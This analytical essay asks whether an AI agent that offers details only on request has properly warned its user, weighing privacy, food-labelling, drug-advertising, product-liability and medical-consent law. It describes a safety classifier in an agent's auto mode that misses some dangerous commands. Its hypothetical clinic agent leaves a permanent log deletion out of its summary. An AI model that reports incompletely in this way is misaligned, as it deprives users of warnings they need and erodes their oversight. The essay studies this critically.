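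The calculation also counts every important disclosure equally, and an average can hide a large loss for a few people. If the agent treats the access log as routine because 980 of 1,000 clinics never need it, the 20 clinics in a dispute each lose a warning worth $13,500 on the earlier figures. If each manager had a 70% chance of noticing that warning in the first layer, the expected loss across the 20 clinics is $189,000. Those managers are also unlikely to ask about something the agent has never mentioned.

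Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many subscribers in August 2026, is a working example of such a filter. A separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then tries to find a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

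The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). People refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything it let through would have added little in that test. But anyone who read those commands could see they were dangerous. Deleting an old account after moving its files is ordinary, and the manager has asked the agent to do it. A filter that looks for dangerous actions could let the deletion through because the danger comes from the clinic's dispute.

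People can also choose what the agent brings to them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent do all the coding on his own work without asking him, but reviews each comment it writes on other people's work before it is posted. The clinic could tell its agent to report only jobs that affect patients or outside firms. That rule would cover the broken links and the billing firm's access, but not the log, which only the clinic's own staff use. Adding a rule about permanent deletions would cover the log too.

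Whatever rule the agent follows, somebody should check the items it leaves out. If it leaves out 50 a day, that is about 1,100 a month. If 11 of those mattered, an auditor who read 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 11. The manager couldn't find them by reading the notices she gets, because she would see the same notices if nothing had gone wrong.

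## Does a warning available on request count as a warning?

Suppose the clinic's agent closes the old storage account, and the access log disappears in the middle of the dispute. The manager complains that nobody warned her. The agent's supplier replies that the log was on a list she could have opened, and that the agent would have told her if she had asked. Both are telling the truth, but one of them has to bear the $15,000 loss.

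Courts and regulators have dealt with similar disputes over privacy notices, food labels, drug advertisements and power tools. They can apply an opportunity standard, under which a warning counts if the person had a fair chance to learn about the danger. The manager would then bear the loss because she didn't look. Or they can apply a receipt standard, under which a serious warning counts only if it reached the person. The company would then bear the loss unless the agent had made sure the manager knew.

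If the opportunity to read a warning is enough, a company can easily protect itself by adding text that few people will read. In 2024, the law firm Linklaters reported figures from nearly 20 British public bodies showing that people who opened a privacy notice spent an average of 48 seconds on it, although the average notice was 7,400 words long. Visitors spent 28 seconds on the 22,000-word notice of the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law. Linklaters blames regulators for fining companies that leave out details, because this leads companies to protect themselves with longer notices. The sample was small, and the firm is not neutral, since it represented Experian in the case described below.

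If a warning counts only when people receive it, companies have to interrupt people and test them. That can fail too. More than half of the parents who had to pass Ma and colleagues' quiz before consenting never passed it.

English contract law tends to require only that customers have a reasonable opportunity to read the terms. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), which Linklaters discusses, the Court of Appeal accepted that a trader cannot force customers to read its terms. The trader only has to take reasonable steps to bring them to customers' attention, for example with a link.

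### Two clicks away

European privacy regulators expect more than a link. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) contains the fullest official advice on layering. The regulators acknowledge a tension in the law's demand that notices be both complete and concise, and they recommend layers to ease it. The first layer should say who is using the data, for what purpose and what rights the person has, as well as whatever will affect the person most and whatever could surprise them. This is close to ranking consequences by how much harm a warning would prevent, which would put the access log in the first layer.

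The Working Party also lists a chatbot's answers to questions as one way to make information accessible, but it says people should not have to search for the information. In an app, the information should never be more than two taps away, and the full text should also be available in one place.

The Article 29 Working Party comes closest to requiring that people receive a warning in its advice on changes to a company's practices. Because most users only glance at announcements of such changes, it wants companies to choose a method that ensures most recipients notice them. It considers it unfair to tell people to keep checking the notice for updates. An AI agent that changes its plan halfway through a migration raises the same problem, since the manager has no reason to ask again about something she has already approved.

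This advice is not law, as the Information Commissioner learned in a long dispute with Experian. Experian is best known for credit reports, but it also sells marketing data, for which it keeps profiles of about 51 million people, almost the whole adult population of the United Kingdom. A profile can contain up to 370 predictions about a person's circumstances and habits. Experian explained all this on a website. A loan applicant could reach it by following a link in the lender's privacy notice to a general notice about credit agencies, then a second link from there. In 2020, the Commissioner ordered Experian to notify people directly.

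The dispute ended when three Upper Tribunal judges dismissed the Commissioner's appeal in *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024). Data protection law excuses a company from sending people information that they already have. The judges held that people can have information without reading it, just as someone who ignores a posted privacy notice still has the notice. Experian's main website had 7 million visitors, but only about 130,000 internet addresses had visited the explanation. The judges did not conclude from this that the explanation was hard to reach, since research shows that most people don't read privacy policies.

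The ruling is narrower than a company with an unread second layer might hope. How much transparency the law requires depends on how sensitive the data are, how surprising their use is, what harm could follow and what it would cost to do more. The lower tribunal had found that the worst likely outcome for anyone was receiving a marketing leaflet that matched their interests better than a random one, and the Commissioner did not contest this. The appeal judges could only correct legal errors, and nobody had argued that the lower tribunal was irrational to find the links clear enough. Experian had also lost in the lower tribunal over a smaller group of people who had received no notice at all.

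The Upper Tribunal also declined to say that people have information whenever they have some means of getting to it, "even if research or inquiry on their part is involved". Whether they have it is a question of fact and degree. A link labelled as leading to Experian's privacy information shows people where to look, but when an agent offers to answer questions, the manager gets the log only if she thinks to ask.

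The Commissioner also complained that the opening pages of Experian's website emphasised the benefits of its work and left the more striking facts for later pages. The lower tribunal had looked through the site and found those facts prominent enough, and the appeal judges let that finding stand. Barristers writing in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* accept the tribunals' reading of the legislation but still describe the outcome as "a pretty long way from the spirit of transparency".

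### A code on a food packet

The US Congress ordered a study of one kind of second layer before companies had to comply with the rules on it. Under a 2016 law, manufacturers must disclose bioengineered ingredients (those with certain kinds of genetic modification). They may use printed text, a symbol or an electronic link, usually a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. The words beside the code may say only "Scan here for more food information" or an updated equivalent. Like the clinic agent's offer to "show the other 37", this wording doesn't indicate what the person would find.

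After reading the study, which the consulting firm Deloitte carried out, the Department of Agriculture concluded that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the disclosure through electronic links "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". The law required the department to respond by providing "additional and comparable options". It left the QR code unchanged and let manufacturers use a text-message service as another option. In 2022, a district court held that this broke the law because the department had to fix the QR option and had no power to add a separate one. But the judge left both rules in force while the department rewrote them, partly to avoid disrupting shoppers' access to the information.

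The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025). It noted that the department itself had found the access inadequate, so keeping the rules would prolong the problem. It told the district court to strike the rules down from a future date, to give manufacturers time to change their labels. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the QR rule was unlawful, because the government had not appealed against that part of the earlier decision. In August 2026, the district court set the date at 1 January 2028, according to *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), a statement from the Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that brought the case.

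The litigation shows that a second layer can fail legally if people can't use it where they need it. It does not establish a receipt standard, because Congress had asked about technological obstacles and the case did not depend on whether shoppers who could scan a code would bother to.

Together with Experian, this suggests that a log showing that only 2.5% of managers opened the second layer might not be enough evidence against an agent, because the company could say that the others weren't interested. A test in which managers tried and failed to find out what would happen to their records would be more damaging. McDonald and colleagues ran that kind of test on layered privacy notices, which did badly on several questions. In Experian's more favourable survey, 94% of people found the opt-out button from the introductory page. The lower tribunal called the survey useful but not definitive.

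### Television drug advertisements

American television drug advertisements have used layered risk disclosures for nearly three decades. Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025) explains that the "adequate provision" rule lets an advertisement give a general spoken statement of the major risks if it also tells viewers where to find the full labelling, such as on a website or through a free telephone number. The FDA accepted this because the list of risks that companies print in magazines "would take many minutes to read or scroll down a TV screen", according to AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising*.

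On 9 September 2025, the Trump administration announced it would end the arrangement. A presidential memorandum, quoted in Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*, directs the health department to increase "the amount of information regarding any risks". The FDA now calls the rule a loophole. It argues that companies have misused it to conceal critical safety risks, leading people to take drugs inappropriately, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

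The rule has not changed yet. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) reports that the FDA has scheduled a proposal for December 2026. RAPS's *Experts ending adequate provision would shut down prescription drug ads* notes that the agency does not always keep to such timetables. Even if the proposal comes out on time, the current rule will probably last well into 2027, because Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Adequate Provision Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*, expects a comment period of 60 to 90 days to follow.

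The proposal would make companies include a full "brief summary" of the risks, which is long despite its name, in the advertisement itself. This goes further than the FDA's complaint requires. If companies are hiding critical risks, the agency could make them include those risks in the spoken statement and leave the minor ones on the website. In the experiment that FDA officials helped run, viewers remembered the serious risks better when the list was shorter. Levy and Wasserstein think the longer advertisements could cost so much that the rule would effectively ban them. Because the rule may end the advertisements altogether, it is poor evidence that regulators now think long lists inform people better.

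### "See the owner's manual"

Product liability offers the closest parallel to leaving a grave danger out of the first layer. In *Broussard v. Continental Oil* (1983), a Louisiana appeals court considered a natural gas explosion set off by sparks from an electric drill. The manual warned against using the drill near explosive gas, but the drill itself carried only an instruction to see the manual. The court sided with the manufacturer, reasoning that the drill had about ten comparable hazards and that people would read none of the warnings if all of them were put on the drill.

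Other judges have been less willing to blame someone who did not read a warning. In *Rhodes v. Interstate Battery* (1984), a man who had not read the warning on a car battery lit a match near it, and the battery exploded. A federal appeals court, applying Georgia law, held that his failure to read the warning did not necessarily defeat his claim, because he was arguing that the company should have done more to make people notice it. A jury could therefore consider whether the company had presented the warning well enough.

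These two decisions don't establish a general rule, and they may differ because the products were different. A battery maker whose product has one danger that stands out can print that warning in large letters. The Louisiana court thought that singling out sparks would treat them as more important than the drill's other hazards, and it saw no good reason to do that.

### Must serious risks come first?

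None of these decisions made a company prove that people had read a warning. To that extent, the normal legal standard is that people had an opportunity to read it. But the opportunity had to be real, and the more serious or surprising the information, the harder it usually was to justify leaving it out of the first layer. Experian won partly because so little was at stake. European regulators want serious or surprising information in the first layer, and American television advertisements have to state the major risks aloud.

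*Broussard* shows that this is only a tendency. The warning about a danger that could kill stayed in the manual because putting it on the drill would have meant adding the other warnings too. The clinic's agent is in a better position than the drill maker because its 40 consequences differ greatly in importance, and one line can mention the two that are both permanent and potentially serious.

### An agent that could have spoken

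The companies in these cases couldn't talk to each reader. An advertiser has a minute of airtime, and a drill maker has a few square centimetres of plastic. A drill also can't detect gas and refuse to start. The clinic's agent closes the account itself, so it can mention the log just before doing so. If the company argues that there was no room for the warning, it has to explain why the agent didn't mention the log later, when nothing else was on the screen.

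The agent also has information that the manager doesn't know she lacks. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in medicine in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The woman had said she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked about that particular risk. Her son was born with severe disabilities. The judges thought it unrealistic to rely on patients to ask about risks they may not know exist. They held that doctors must volunteer any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would.

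The judges added that a doctor does not meet this duty by bombarding the patient with technical detail, so showing the manager all 40 items wouldn't meet it either. The law on doctors does not automatically apply to software companies, and losing a log is much less serious than injuring a child. But the reasoning depends on what each side knows, and in that respect the manager is much more like the patient than someone who ignores a link to a privacy policy.

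The agent controls the list, which is a further reason to hold its supplier responsible. If the supplier bears no loss when a hidden item causes harm, it gains nothing by improving the list. On the figures used earlier, the 20 clinics in a dispute lose $300,000 between them, and asking every manager a single question could prevent most of that loss. A supplier would have the agent ask if it had to pay the $300,000, but it might not if it could avoid paying by pointing to the second layer, especially if questions slowed down approvals.

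However, a supplier that had to pay whenever an omitted item later caused harm would have the agent list everything. Product labels grew so long for the same reason. After an accident, it always seems that there was room for the missing warning, because nobody is thinking about the other 36 items that were equally worth including.

A fairer test would be whether the agent chose sensibly given what it knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. In the earlier table, warning about the log was worth $270 to the average clinic, and warning about the billing firm $100. So an agent that named the billing firm and left out the log had chosen badly before anything went wrong, and its supplier should bear the loss. Suppose instead that the clinic lost the same amount, $15,000, because one of the renamed folders broke a program that a doctor had written at home. If the agent had no sign that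 the program existed, it was reasonable to leave the folder names in the second layer, and the clinic should bear that loss.

Applying this test requires a record of what the agent knew and how it ranked the consequences. The Working Party already expects companies to be able to justify what they put first in a privacy notice. An agent could save its list and estimates before starting each job, so that neither side could invent them afterwards. Someone other than the supplier should also hold a copy of the record.

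### The freedom to delegate

A good objection to making an agent volunteer so much is that people delegate because they don't want to hear everything. A manager who tells an experienced assistant to move the files and use his judgement doesn't expect a briefing, and she accepts that he will sometimes get things wrong. If the law counted a warning only when she had demonstrably taken it in, she could not make the same arrangement with an AI, even if she understood the trade-off and thought the time saved was worth an occasional loss. The Supreme Court allowed for a similar choice in *Montgomery*, where it accepted that a patient may decide not to discuss the risks.

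A receipt standard could also reward a manager for not asking when she suspects the answer. She could let the agent go ahead and then make the agent's supplier pay for any losses.

But "use your judgement" covers only the kinds of risk she had in mind when she said it. She probably meant folder names and slow searches, but she may not have meant the permanent loss of evidence. The agent knows this, so it can't reasonably treat her instruction as consent to that loss. People who delegate to human experts rely on the same understanding. For example, a client who leaves the details of a house purchase to her lawyer still expects the lawyer to tell her if the land floods.

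One way to respect both concerns is to require that the user actually be told what type of consequence to expect, but only be given an opportunity to learn the details. The agent could tell her that closing the account will permanently delete some records and ask whether she wants to know which. If she says no, she has made a real choice and should bear the loss. She could also make that choice in advance by giving the agent a standing instruction about deletions. The supplier could not rely on a general clause in its terms of service saying that she had agreed to hear nothing, because she would only have had an opportunity to read that clause.

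Even an informed refusal settles the matter only between the manager and the supplier. The log also protects the clinic's patients, who may one day need to know which staff opened their files. The patients did not hire the agent and had no chance to ask it questions.
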